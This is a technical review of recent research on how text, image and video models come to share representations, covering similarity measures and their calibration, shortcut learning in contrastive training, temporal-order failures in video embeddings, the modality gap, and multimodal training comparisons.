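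Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two modalities disagree mainly about the arrangement of items within a category, but their figures seem less clear-cut. Within single categories, RSA between the modalities was 77 to 85% of the level between vision models. For category averages, it was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. These percentages are much higher than the 51 to 58% for all pairs of photographs. Nearly all of those pairs come from different categories, so much of the disagreement may be about how details of individual photographs, such as the background, affect distances across categories.

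In another of their tests, the neighbour score fell when they added more captions per image (up to 11) or more images per caption (up to 12), partly because an image's nearest neighbour was now often another image for the same caption. A version of the score that allowed for this stayed stable, so the fall reflects how the score is calculated more than the models themselves.

The scaling test showed the same pattern on 100,000 videos and 100,000 audio clips. Agreement fell for small fixed k and held steady when k was 1% of the collection. Stronger language models agreed only slightly more with the video encoder, and no more with the audio encoder. The audio captions were very short, which may explain the flat audio result. These tests are less conclusive than the image tests because they covered fewer models and much smaller collections.

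### What unrelated models would score

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some measures give high scores to models with nothing in common. Two sets of random embeddings, each with 1,024 items and 1,024 dimensions, have a CKA of about 0.5, because so many dimensions produce a lot of accidental correlation. Wider models therefore tend to look more alike. Deeper models do too, because researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers, and two models with 24 and 32 layers have 768 possible pairs.

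Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, then repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of layers. After many shuffles, they take the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed as the threshold:

calibrated score = max(0, (observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold))

For example, a CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of language and vision models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and language-model strength from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They found the same contrast with video encoders, although only the larger ones showed a clear trend. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is a coarse measure, so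 the "local" agreement that survives calibration is agreement on categories. This seems right, since calibration removes accidental agreement but doesn't make the neighbourhoods smaller.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the contrast is between relationships and distances, whatever the scale. To compare relationships across a whole collection, the paper connects all the items with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that two models share. In the ball-and-cat example, the two trees share two of their five links. After calibration, stronger models shared more links, but this trend flattened as the lengths of the links had to match more closely. Video and text models showed the same pattern. However, a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour,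 and these links make up at least half of the tree, so the result is less independent of local agreement than the word "global" suggests.

A possible reason for this pattern comes from Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. They model an embedding as

f(X) = A(Z ⊙ M) + noise

where Z lists which attributes item X has, M is the weight a particular model gives each attribute, and the columns of A are the directions that represent them. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If two models share Z but differ in M and A, items with many attributes in common will be close together in both spaces, while the exact distances will differ. As evidence, Bangachev and colleagues extracted sparse features from a range of models, and these features typically agreed more across models than the full embeddings did. In this account, though,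 Z contains only ones and zeros. Two models could share the attribute "falling" without sharing any measure of how fast.

### Noisy captions and fairer comparisons

Two people who caption the same clip mention different things, and this lowers the measured agreement even if a text encoder represents the clip itself perfectly well. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, separates the two effects. If a and b are the embeddings of one image and one caption, then under his assumptions

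CKA(a, b) = CKA* · Rₐ · R_b

CKA* is the agreement between each scene's average embeddings, and Rₐ and R_b are reliabilities between 0 and 1. A text encoder has high reliability if different captions of one scene get similar embeddings. Kutlu compared DINOv2 with 16 language models on 3,200 photographs and 5,000 video clips. The results for a 6.9-billion-parameter language model, Pythia, and a 22-million-parameter sentence encoder, MiniLM, were:

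| Text model and data | CKA with one caption | Text reliability | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, photographs | 0.407 | 0.606 | 0.672 |
| MiniLM, photographs | 0.517 | 0.796 | 0.650 |
| Pythia, video | 0.171 | 0.350 | 0.546 |
| MiniLM, video | 0.268 | 0.577 | 0.516 |

MiniLM leads only because its embeddings depend less on wording than those of the other models. Differences in this reliability also explain why larger Pythia models agreed less with DINOv2 before correction. A trend with model size can therefore come from how models handle wording, so the flattening that Koepke and colleagues found is harder to interpret.

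The correction worked fairly well. On video, Kutlu used two captions per clip to predict the agreement with the average of 6, 12 or 18 others, and the mean error was at most 0.004. A similar test on photographs was too imprecise to meet the standard he had set in advance. The corrected score measures agreement with what people typically mention, so it can't recover details that captioners habitually leave out, such as the ball's speed.

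For photographs, the correction nearly closes the gap for Pythia. DINOv2's corrected agreement with Pythia was 0.672, and its agreement with the most similar image encoder from another family was 0.679. For video, the corresponding figures were 0.546 and 0.684. The near-tie on photographs is consistent with Koepke and colleagues' finding of a small gap in coarse structure, because CKA depends mostly on that structure.

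*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compares the neighbour scores of separately trained text and image models with those of untrained networks, models trained on image-text pairs, and pairs of models from a single modality. With 1,024 items, k = 10 and good captions, separately trained text and image models scored above 0.3, higher than CLIP but lower than Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a newer model trained on both modalities. Pairs of models from the same modality scored about 0.5. CLIP can still be good at matching captions to images despite its lower score, because its training rewards putting each caption near its own image, not giving images and captions the same neighbours.

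Herbst and colleagues also found the link with language-model strength again with better captions. The correlation between agreement and scores on a general-knowledge test was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 when a language model cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so clean, informative captions seem to matter more than long ones. Agreement did not correlate significantly with arithmetic ability. The Wikipedia captions probably explain part of the levelling-off that Koepke and colleagues saw. This doesn't affect Koepke and colleagues' finding about fine detail, because Herbst and colleagues also used neighbourhoods of about 1%.

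### Whether coarse agreement is enough for a world model

Coarse agreement is not enough to predict motion, because a space that only groups videos of falling objects together can't distinguish a fast ball from a slow one. It may be enough to give a planner its goal in words, since the embedding of "ball on floor" only has to be close to the right group of video embeddings.

The neighbour score can't establish whether the encoders represent finer information such as speed. If the score is low, both encoders might still represent speed but give it different weight, and a fitted map could then recover it, much as a linear map recovered the match between text and thermal images in ImageBind. If the score is high, the neighbours could match because of the furniture. Finding out would require testing for speed directly, which none of these studies did.

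### Text and video over time

Zhu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Reflections*, measured agreement between text and video with 1,024 clips of about ten seconds, each with ten captions by different people. Using more frames and captions increased the neighbour score considerably without any retraining. For the video encoder VideoMAEv2 and the language model Gemma 2, they fitted the formula

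score = 0.41 − 0.15 F^(−0.75) − 0.13 C^(−1.30)

where F is the number of frames and C the number of captions. With 16 frames, going from one caption to ten raises the predicted score from 0.26 to 0.38. The low scores of earlier studies were therefore partly due to the small amount of data for each item. But the formula levels off at 0.41, so more data of this kind wouldn't produce full agreement.

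Extra frames can help by showing more of the scene, so a gain from adding them doesn't necessarily come from motion. Averaging an image model's embeddings over eight frames discards their order, but it still raised the best score for image models from about 0.206 to 0.223.

Zhu and colleagues tested how the models represent the order of events, using 180 synthetic clips in which one coloured circle appears before or after another. For "a red circle appears after a blue circle", the closest caption in the language models' spaces was typically "a blue circle appears after a red circle", which uses the same words but describes the opposite event. "A blue circle appears before a red circle", which means the same thing as the original, was further away. The video models ranked the related clips differently. This is a serious problem for a world model, because "the ball was on the table, then on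 the floor" and its reverse would also be close together. However, the embeddings came from fairly shallow layers of the language models, so deeper layers might do better.

Zhu and colleagues replaced the captions of real videos with versions that put the same events in a different order. Agreement between the video and text models fell slightly, and it fell most for the video models that had agreed best with text. Those models may represent some temporal order, but most of the measured agreement evidently doesn't depend on it.

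Among video models trained without text, those whose representations were more similar to Gemma's were also better at estimating depth and camera position and at tracking objects, tasks that have little to do with language. The correlation was weak for tracking individual points. This matters for world models because predicting a fall requires something close to following exact positions.

### Directions between embeddings

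Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, compare the direction from one item to another instead of the items' positions. After rotating one space to fit the other, they compute

cos(aᵢ − aⱼ, bᵢ − bⱼ)

where a and b are the two models' embeddings of items i and j. Suppose a video encoder puts "ball on table" at (2, 1) and "ball on floor" at (2, 0), while a text encoder puts them at (−2, 1) and (−2, 0). The positions disagree badly, with cosines of −0.6 and −1, but the direction from table to floor is (0, −1) in both spaces, so its cosine is 1.

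Across 44 vision and language models, the average cosine between vision and language directions was 0.31 for individual photographs and captions, and 0.49 for averages over concepts such as "dog". For positions, the figures were 0.19 and 0.25. Randomly initialised networks scored near zero on directions, so this agreement comes from training. DINOv2, which was trained without text, agreed with Llama 3 almost exactly as well as CLIP did, so the vision model doesn't need to be trained on text.

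Directions score higher than positions partly because of how the scores are calculated. As in the example, a constant offset between two spaces lowers the score for positions but cancels out of the score for directions, and Shang and colleagues did not remove each model's offset. The agreement on directions is still evidence of shared structure, but the gap between the two scores is weak evidence that directions are special.

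If the direction from "on table" to "on floor" were the same in text and video, a planner could use a sentence to determine which way to move a video embedding. But Shang and colleagues measured directions between different photographs, such as a dog and a cat, not between successive states of one scene. Their results also fit the coarse pattern, because directions between whole concepts agreed better than directions between individual items.

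### Stitching world models together

Li and colleagues, who trained predictors on top of different frozen image encoders, also tracked how similar the predictors were to each other during training. The encoders' embeddings were already somewhat similar. After one pass through the training data, the predictors' internal embeddings were usually less similar to each other than the encoders' were. By the tenth pass, their similarity had often risen again, especially for SigLIP, an image encoder trained with text, and MAE, an image encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures.

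Learning to predict the same environment probably made the predictors more like each other, since they were generally not becoming more like their own encoders during this time. However, the ResNet predictor never converged with the others, and the similarity sometimes rose and sometimes fell with longer training.

Similar neighbours don't guarantee that one model can use another's embeddings, so Li and colleagues tested this by *stitching*. They took the first three layers of one predictor and the last three of another, froze both, and trained only small networks to connect them. They then used the result to plan in two simulated navigation tasks:

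| First half, second half | Maze success (%) | Wall success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 alone | 100 | 90 |
| SigLIP alone | 100 | 86 |
| MAE alone | 88 | 56 |
| DINOv2, SigLIP | 90 | 62 |
| SigLIP, DINOv2 | 76 | 64 |
| DINOv2, MAE | 84 | 42 |
| SigLIP, MAE | 88 | 50 |
| MAE, DINOv2 | 74 | 2 |
| MAE, SigLIP | 72 | 0 |

Planning here relies on latent rollouts, so errors accumulate. Success rates of 72 to 90% in the maze therefore suggest that the halves are usefully compatible. The connecting networks may account for some of this success, and stitching to untrained layers would show how much.

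The results on the wall task are much less encouraging. Li and colleagues divide each stitched success rate by the product of the two original rates, which makes the results look better than they are. SigLIP followed by MAE gets 0.50 / (0.86 × 0.56), or 1.04, although it succeeded less often than either model alone. They attribute the failures with MAE in front to the fact that MAE plans poorly on this task, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same three layers supported 56% success when MAE's own later layers followed them. Those three layers held at least some of the necessary information, but the connecting networks didn't make it usable.

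All of these models received camera images of the same simulated environments. The results show that predictors built on different image encoders can be partly interchangeable, but not that predictors trained on text, video and simulator data would be. A harder test would be to train one predictor on a simulator's log of a ball falling and another on video of the same falls, then stitch the two together and check where the combined model predicts the ball will land.

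## What contrastive training keeps and what it discards

A model can predict a ball's fall from an embedding only if the embedding contains the ball's position and velocity. Contrastive training on videos and captions doesn't require the embedding to contain either. It rewards features that distinguish the right caption from the others in the batch, and static features such as objects and colours are usually enough.

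### How little information a match needs

Picking one caption out of N equally likely ones takes log₂ N bits, because a yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of candidates. A batch of 1,024 takes 10 bits, and a batch of 32,768 takes 15. If the clips in a batch show 32 kinds of object in 8 colours on 4 kinds of furniture, there are 32 × 8 × 4 = 1,024 possible combinations. When each clip shows a different combination, an encoder could match every clip with its caption without representing any motion.

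Real features divide a batch less neatly than this. If every clip had ten random yes-or-no features, some clips would have the same values for all ten by chance, and an encoder that guessed between them would pick the right caption about 63% of the time. But with 20 random features, 99.9% of clips would be unique in their batch, and a video contains far more than 20 bits of information.

The same limit applies to InfoNCE, the usual contrastive loss. Measured in bits, the bound that van den Oord and colleagues proved can be rearranged as

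average loss ≥ log₂ N − I

where I is the information that the embeddings of matched pairs share. If they share 6 bits, the loss in a batch of 1,024 can't fall below 4 bits. If they share 10, it could fall to zero, and more information would then bring no further reward.

Encoding "red ball, table" is enough to match the ball clip to its caption unless another clip in the batch also shows a red ball and a table. Encoding speed helps only if the batch contains a nearly identical clip with different motion and the captions mention the difference. Suppose that, for any given clip, one clip in 100,000 is nearly identical but moves differently. A random batch of 1,024 then includes such a counterpart for about 1% of its clips, and a batch of 32,768 for about 28%. Larger batches therefore help, but not if both captions read "a red ball rolls off a table".

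This argument shows only that training can succeed when the encoder doesn't represent speed. An encoder might still represent speed because it learned to in earlier training, or because speed is correlated with features that help it meet the training objective.

### Shared, caption-specific and irrelevant information

Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, divide the information in an image according to which of its captions mention it. Suppose two people caption a clip of the ball as "a red ball rolls off a table" and "a ball rolls off a kitchen table". For an observation x with captions a and b, the categories are:

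- Shared information, I(x; a; b), which both captions mention. Here it is the ball, the table and the rolling.
- Caption-specific information, I(x; a | b) and I(x; b | a), which only one caption mentions. Here it is "red" for the first caption and "kitchen" for the second.
- Irrelevant information, H(x | a, b), which neither caption mentions, such as the ball's speed.

"Irrelevant" here means irrelevant to matching captions. For a world model, the speed is among the most relevant things in the clip.

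The paper's theorem states that contrastive training produces image embeddings with only the information needed to match one caption, so they never contain everything mentioned across all the captions. The argument assumes that training discards whatever the current caption doesn't need. Bleeker and colleagues acknowledge that the loss doesn't explicitly require this, so their experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

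### Planted identifiers

In these experiments, each image got a unique number, pasted across the top as handwritten digits and added to the end of each of its captions. The caption of one baseball photograph, for example, ended in "1 0 1 9 9 2". The number has nothing to do with the scene, but it is enough to match every image with its captions. The original picture and words were still there, so an encoder that learned everything useful would still have represented the scene as well as before.

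They fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP and trained a much smaller model, VSE++, from scratch, using the captioned photographs of Flickr30k and COCO. The score is the sum of six percentages, so its maximum is 600. The percentages measure how often the right match came first, in the top five and in the top ten, when searching from image to caption and from caption to image.

When the test data also had identifiers, both models scored a perfect 600. The table gives their scores on ordinary test data, with and without two remedies:

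| Model and data | Trained without identifiers | Trained with identifiers | Identifiers plus latent target decoding | Identifiers plus implicit feature modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 | 495.2 |
| CLIP, COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 | 235.5 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 | 3.2 |
| VSE++, COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 0.7 |

VSE++ had learned almost nothing except the identifiers. CLIP performed worse after fine-tuning than before, so the training had suppressed features it already had.

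Bleeker and colleagues tested whether the digits had hurt the models simply by making the training images look unlike the test images. They put identifiers on only the images or only the captions, so that the identifiers couldn't help with matching. CLIP's scores didn't fall and those of VSE++ fell only slightly, so the models had been ignoring the scene because the identifiers made it unnecessary.

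They also varied how many bits the identifiers carried by drawing them at random from smaller or larger ranges. With zero bits, every pair had the same number and the scores didn't change. The more bits they used, the worse the models did once the identifiers were removed. This fits the log₂ N argument, because each extra bit reduces what the encoder needs to learn from the scene.

Both remedies worked only partly. Latent target decoding also trains the model to predict another sentence encoder's embedding of the caption from its own caption embedding, which makes it harder for the caption encoder to discard most of the sentence. Implicit feature modification disturbs the features that currently separate right answers from wrong ones, which pushes the encoder to find others. It helped CLIP more than latent target decoding did, but it did not help VSE++, perhaps because a model trained from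 scratch had no other features to use.

Ordinary captions rarely contain a perfect shortcut like a serial number, so these drops probably overstate what happens in normal training. But an encoder can still neglect motion if objects and colours are easier to learn and are enough to tell apart the examples in most batches.

### Word order and relations

A random batch also rarely tests word order. A batch that contains "the cat pushes the dog" will almost never contain "the dog pushes the cat", so an encoder can usually find the right caption from the set of words alone.

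The 2022 test Winoground was an early demonstration of the problem. Each item has two images and two captions that use the same words in different orders, and the models of the time did poorly at matching each caption to its image. In 2023, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported that contrastive models often treat a caption as a bag of words, with little sensitivity to word order or to which object has which property. *Concrete Jungle* (2026) attributes the failure mainly to the contrastive objective.

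The usual remedy is to add hard negatives, which are wrong answers that differ from the right one only in the neglected respect. For example, a program might swap two nouns in a caption. According to *Concrete Jungle*, recent studies found that this significantly reduces the problem. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) questions this approach because language models sometimes fail to write suitable negatives and are expensive to run. Longer, denser captions are also expensive, and contrastive models need additional techniques to use them.

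Hard negatives can also introduce new shortcuts. If a program turns "a red ball rolls off a table" into "a table rolls off a red ball", an encoder can learn to reject the second caption because it is absurd, without using the video.

### The order of events in video

A reversed clip is a clean hard negative because it has the same frames as the original in the opposite order. In reverse, the ball rises from the floor and lands on the table. In *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval*, Oyama, Lienhart and Satoh (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a current embedding model with eight billion parameters, on 990 clips. Given a description, the model ranked the right clip first 89.5% of the time. This fell to 55.5% when they added a reversed copy of each clip to the collection. A model that ignored direction would have scored about 45%, so this one used direction only slightly.

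The weakness was mostly on the video side. The embeddings of a clip and its reversed copy had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 and an average distance of 0.29. The embeddings of their descriptions, such as a hand pushing a cup and a hand pulling it, were 0.67 apart on average. The vector from one description to the other was also almost perpendicular to the vector from one clip to the other, with a cosine of 0.09. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found that language models place captions with opposite event orders close together, but those captions used the same words. "Push" and "pull" are different words, so even a bag-of-words representation separates them.

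Oyama and colleagues found the missing information inside the network by training simple classifiers on the outputs of its 36 layers. Accuracy peaked at layer 15 for telling forward clips from reversed ones and at layer 25 for telling opposite actions apart, then declined towards the output on both tasks. Accuracy on a control task that could be solved from appearance held steady at 79% from layer 25 onwards. The network therefore extracts some information about time but loses part of it before the embedding, as we'd expect if the training objective rarely required it.

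Hard negatives helped, but at a cost. Training on reversed and shuffled clips reduced the model's average accuracy on six ordinary retrieval tests from 58.4% to 50.1% when all the language model's weights could change. An earlier method that used only text reduced it to 44.8%. To prevent this, Oyama and colleagues added a penalty for moving any embedding away from its original position. They also gave extra weight to the margin

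m = s(clip, description) − s(reversed clip, description)

where s is cosine similarity, with a loss of log(1 + exp(−m/τ)) and a matching term for the reversed description. The resulting model kept its 58.4% on ordinary retrieval and raised its score with reversed copies from 55.5% to 63.2%. It also improved by 11 and 13 points on opposite actions from two collections it hadn't trained on. On Vinoground, which uses minimal pairs of captions with different event orders, it gained 2.4 points but remained below chance.

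Models that average separately encoded frames give a video of a fall and its reverse identical embeddings. In *ViTAL-X*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) replaced the average with a small network that receives each frame's position in time. They edited the training clips and captions to match, adding "in reverse" to the caption of a reversed clip and joining the captions of joined clips with "then" in the same order. The correct caption had to score at least 0.2 higher in similarity to the clip than its altered version. They also discarded machine-written wrong captions that read unnaturally, so the model could rely less on absurd wording to reject them.

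Their model has 0.4 billion parameters and was trained on about a million clips, but on tests of time order it outperformed models with seven billion parameters and models trained on 600 times more data. They conclude that scale alone doesn't fix the problem, and the Qwen results also suggest this. Other training objectives can have the same problem. *The Shape of Time* (2026) argues that models trained to answer questions about videos in words also aren't explicitly rewarded for representing order when static cues or typical phrasing are enough to produce the answer. It adds a contrastive loss between a video and reordered versions of it.

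These remedies teach fairly coarse distinctions. A model can tell "ball then cat" from "cat then ball" using two time-stamped still frames, and a fall from its reverse using only the direction of motion. Neither task requires it to distinguish 1 metre per second from 2. Training it to do so would require clips at different speeds, paired with captions or simulator logs that record those speeds.

### Measuring the modality gap

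Contrastive training also tends to leave a modality gap between images and captions. Its usual measure is the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding:

gap = ‖mean(images) − mean(captions)‖

For embeddings of length 1, it can range from 0 to 2. Researchers also report the average cosine similarity of true pairs, and how accurately a linear classifier can tell the modalities apart.

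A small example shows how a space can have a large gap and still match correctly:

| Scene | Image embedding | Caption embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (0.8, 0, −0.6) |
| Cat | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.8, −0.6) |

The third coordinate records only the modality, and the gap is 1.2. The ball image has a similarity of 0.28 to its own caption and −0.36 to the cat's, so a search over captions returns the right one. But its similarity to the cat image is 0.36, so a search over both images and captions would rank the cat image above the ball's own caption.

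The gap also depends on the scale of the space. In *Closing the Modality Gap via Simplex-Constrained Representations*, Gupta, Reddy and colleagues (2026) made every embedding a list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, like a set of probabilities. With a simple linear adapter on COCO, this cut the gap by 97%, from 0.647 to 0.021. But distances in such a space can be much smaller. When they divided the gap by the spread within each modality, it fell by only 35%, from 0.732 to 0.475, so most of the 97% seems to reflect the change of scale. Retrieval was also slightly worse than with the ordinary linear adapter (0.691 against 0.711 from text to image, and 0.593 against 0.644 from image to text).

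### Why the gap forms

The gap is puzzling because a contrastive loss is lowest when each image and its caption have the same embedding. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and recent evidence suggests that more than one is right.

The first was initial geometry. Before training, a network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and the image and text networks have different cones. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) checked 50 random starting points for CLIP and found that the distance between the two modalities was always much larger than the distance between the items in each modality and their average. They also prove that, for tight and well-separated clusters, the first training steps flatten each cluster along the line between them. The captions closest to the images are strong wrong answers for many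 images at once, so the loss pushes them away from the images, while it pulls the furthest captions closer.

Once both clusters are flat and each item is matched mainly with its partner, the pushes and pulls along this line cancel out. Training keeps aligning the modalities in every other direction but leaves the gap unchanged. The loss can still approach zero because the right caption only has to be closer than the others.

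The contrastive loss can create a gap between two encoders' outputs as well as preserve an existing one. Mager and colleagues trained two encoders on differently distorted copies of the same handwritten digits, starting both from identical weights. At a temperature of 0.01, the encoders' outputs separated almost immediately. The gap reached 0.75, and a linear classifier always correctly identified which encoder had produced an embedding. At temperatures of 0.09 and above, the gap was about 0.07 and the classifier did little better than chance.

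Their explanation concerns errors that the encoders can't avoid. Suppose a digit has a similarity of 0.5 to its true partner and 0.6 to a wrong one. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss is about 10. Moving both similarities towards their average, to 0.54 and 0.56, reduces the loss to about 2.1 without correcting the error. All the similarities can be brought closer together in this way if one modality's embeddings form a tight cluster some distance from the other's. At higher temperatures, errors add less to the loss, so this clustering reduces it less.

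Mismatched pairs, such as images with the wrong captions, also cause unavoidable errors. In *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026) simulated six image-text pairs on a sphere, two of them mismatched, and found that the standard loss was lowest when the modalities were about 60 degrees apart. Mager and colleagues cite a similar, older experiment in which the loss was no longer lowest with a gap once the researchers removed the mismatched pairs or raised the temperature. So the mechanism seems to be the same as in the digit experiment, with a different source of error.

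Another proposed cause of the gap is that images contain more information than captions, so one caption fits many images. This could well enlarge the gap by making errors more common, but it can't be the only cause, since both digit encoders received the same kind of image. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) report related evidence from PaliGemma, which feeds image patches into a language model. When they replaced some image vectors with the nearest word vectors, those positions received more of the model's attention. They attribute this to image vectors containing denser information. However, this is weak evidence about the gap in models like CLIP, because the replacement also changed the modality and PaliGemma doesn't have two encoders trained to match.

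Researchers also disagree about whether the modality gap comes from dimensional collapse, in which embeddings use only some of the available dimensions. In *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) prove that with unlimited data the gap is zero at the lowest loss, even if each modality is confined to a cone. If the modalities have instead collapsed into two different flat subspaces, the gap can't shrink below the smallest angle allowed between them. Yi and colleagues conclude that collapse is the true origin of the gap. Chowers and colleagues reply that collapse is neither necessary nor sufficient, since gaps formed in their simulations even when the starting clusters varied equally in every direction.

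The two results are more compatible than these conclusions suggest. Yi and colleagues describe the lowest loss possible under a constraint, while Chowers and colleagues describe where training actually stops. In the Chowers simulations, training itself flattened the clusters along the gap, so collapse could help the gap persist without having started it.

### When closing the gap helps

Whether closing the gap helps depends on the task and on how it is done. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, tested several CLIP and SigLIP models. Between 94.4% and 99.9% of the squared distance between the modality averages lay along a single direction. They tried four ways of removing it and measured the change in three tasks, given here in points out of 100:

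| Change to the embeddings | Classifying images | Finding captions for images and vice versa | Searching images and captions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract each modality's average along the gap direction | −2.1 | −6.9 | +13.2 |
| Delete the gap direction | −2.1 | −7.1 | +13.5 |
| Delete it and rescale to length 1 | −9.1 | −14.3 | +12.2 |
| Subtract each modality's whole average and rescale | +2.5 | −1.4 | +16.9 |

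Every method improved the mixed search, for the reason given in the ball-and-cat example. In a larger set of tests where the right answer was always in a different modality from the query, the score without correction was 0.0002 out of 1, because items in the query's modality filled the top of the list.

Classification compares one image with the captions of several classes. A constant gap wouldn't affect this comparison, but in real models the captions differ somewhat along the gap direction, so subtracting the average image offset raises some classes' scores and lowers others'. This changed 27% of the predictions. Of all the images, 5.8% went from wrong to right and 7.8% from right to wrong. Rescaling embeddings after deleting a direction also stretches them by different amounts, depending on how much of each lay along that direction. Correcting for this recovered about 95% of the lost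 retrieval performance.

Chowers and colleagues avoided the unequal bonuses by first removing any part of the gap vector along which the captions differ. Adding the remaining vector to every caption changes all their squared distances from an image by the same amount, so the nearest caption stays the same. As they predicted, closing the gap this way didn't change accuracy, but it made the models less sensitive to noise, to rounding of the embeddings and to rephrased answers. When images are far from all the captions, a slight change in a caption's position shifts the decision boundary near them a long way. Bringing the images and captions closer together reduces that shift.

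Grassucci and colleagues reduced the gap during training by penalising the distance between true pairs while spreading the pairs' midpoints over the sphere. On COCO, the gap fell from 0.47 to 0.03, and a measure of how well images and captions clustered by topic rose from 13.0 to 23.6. The share of right answers ranked first fell from 74.6% to 70.3%, a substantial drop, though they describe the effect on retrieval as marginal. A simpler method with a fixed temperature reduced the gap to 0.12 but left the clustering score at 13.0. The better clustering may therefore come as much from other effects of their loss as from the smaller gap.

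A constant gap between text and video embeddings would not harm a planner that ranks predicted video embeddings by their similarity to "the ball is on the floor". The gap would matter if the planner stopped once the distance to the goal fell below a fixed threshold, or if it fed the sentence's embedding into a predictor trained only on video.

### Gap size and shared content

The gap can be zero even when every match is wrong. Suppose an image encoder puts the ball at (1, 0) and the cat at (0, 1), while a text encoder does the reverse. Both averages are (0.5, 0.5), so there is no gap, but each caption is closest to the wrong image. Grassucci and colleagues report a milder case in practice, where one earlier method reduced the gap on a video collection from 0.24 to 0.09 while the average similarity of true pairs fell from 0.27 to 0.07. Equal averages also don't guarantee that the modalities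 overlap. After Sharma and Saxena made the averages equal, images and captions still had distinguishable distributions in 21 of 23 cases.

Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO in several ways that produced very different gaps. In two of them, some of the wrong answers came from the query's own modality, so that moving the modalities apart no longer reduced the loss:

| Training | Gap | Right caption first (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Precision in reading objects from image embeddings (%) |
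|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, temperature starting at 0.01 | 0.88 | 75.8 | 51.9 | 18.2 |
| 1% mixed wrong answers | 0.12 | 75.8 | 54.0 | 17.9 |
| 50% mixed wrong answers | 0.05 | 75.2 | 46.3 | 28.9 |
| Standard loss, temperature rising to 0.70 | 0.02 | 49.7 | 15.5 | 70.5 |

From the first row to the second, the gap nearly vanishes but the other scores barely change. The last two rows both have a tiny gap, but their embeddings are very different. At the high temperature, a linear classifier could identify the objects in an image far more easily, but the model was much worse at finding the right caption and at recognising ImageNet's categories. The size of the gap therefore doesn't predict how much content the embeddings have or what kind.

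Subtracting the same vector from every video embedding can close the gap between video and text, but it can't add the ball's speed to an embedding that lacks it. An encoder that does represent speed may also look worse aligned with text. If a video embedding is (0.8, 0.6), with the scene in the first coordinate and the speed in the second, and its caption's embedding is (1, 0), their similarity is 0.8. Discarding the speed and rescaling the video embedding to length 1 would raise the similarity to 1.

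## Training comparisons that add or remove text, video and simulation data

Contrastive training on captions does little to make an encoder represent speed, but other data or another objective might do more. Testing this requires changing one part of training and keeping the rest the same. Several groups have done this fairly carefully with text and video. The comparable work with simulation is mostly about robots learning to act, which is related to learning to predict but not the same.

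### One model trained on text, images, video and actions

For *Beyond Language Modeling*, researchers at Meta's FAIR lab and New York University trained a single network from scratch on web text, video, captioned images and video labelled with actions. Most multimodal models start out as language models, which makes it hard to tell what they learned from images. This network predicts text one piece at a time in the usual way. For images and video frames, it learns to remove noise, with the loss

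L = ‖v(z_t, t, context) − (z₀ − ε)‖²

where z₀ is the clean embedding of a frame, ε is random noise, and z_t = (1 − t)ε + t z₀ is a blend of the two for some t between 0 and 1. The network's output v has to point from the noise to the clean frame. The context includes any earlier frames and text, so the network also learns to generate the next frame.

Two design choices limit what the experiments can show about motion. The general video has only one frame per second, so a ball that falls for 0.4 seconds appears in mid-air in at most one frame, and 60% of the time in none. The frames also pass through SigLIP 2, a frozen encoder already trained on image-text pairs. Every data mixture used this encoder, so comparisons between mixtures are still fair, but all the models relied on visual features learned with the help of text.

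The researchers compared a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text with models trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data. Adding raw video slightly improved the prediction of held-out web text, while adding captioned web images made it worse. They attribute the harm to the captions, which differ from ordinary text, rather than to the images. In a follow-up with three sources of captions, the sources least like web text did the most harm. Their explanation is plausible, though three sources are too few to be strong evidence for it. On a second, less familiar collection of text, every model trained on a multimodal mixture did somewhat worse than the text-only model.

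Adding text improved results on images more clearly than adding images improved results on text. Image generation improved with added text at every amount of visual data tested. The runs with added text had more training in total, but another experiment kept the total at 100 billion tokens. In that experiment, models trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about images and 80 billion tokens of either video, captioned images or plain text answered such questions better than a model trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone.

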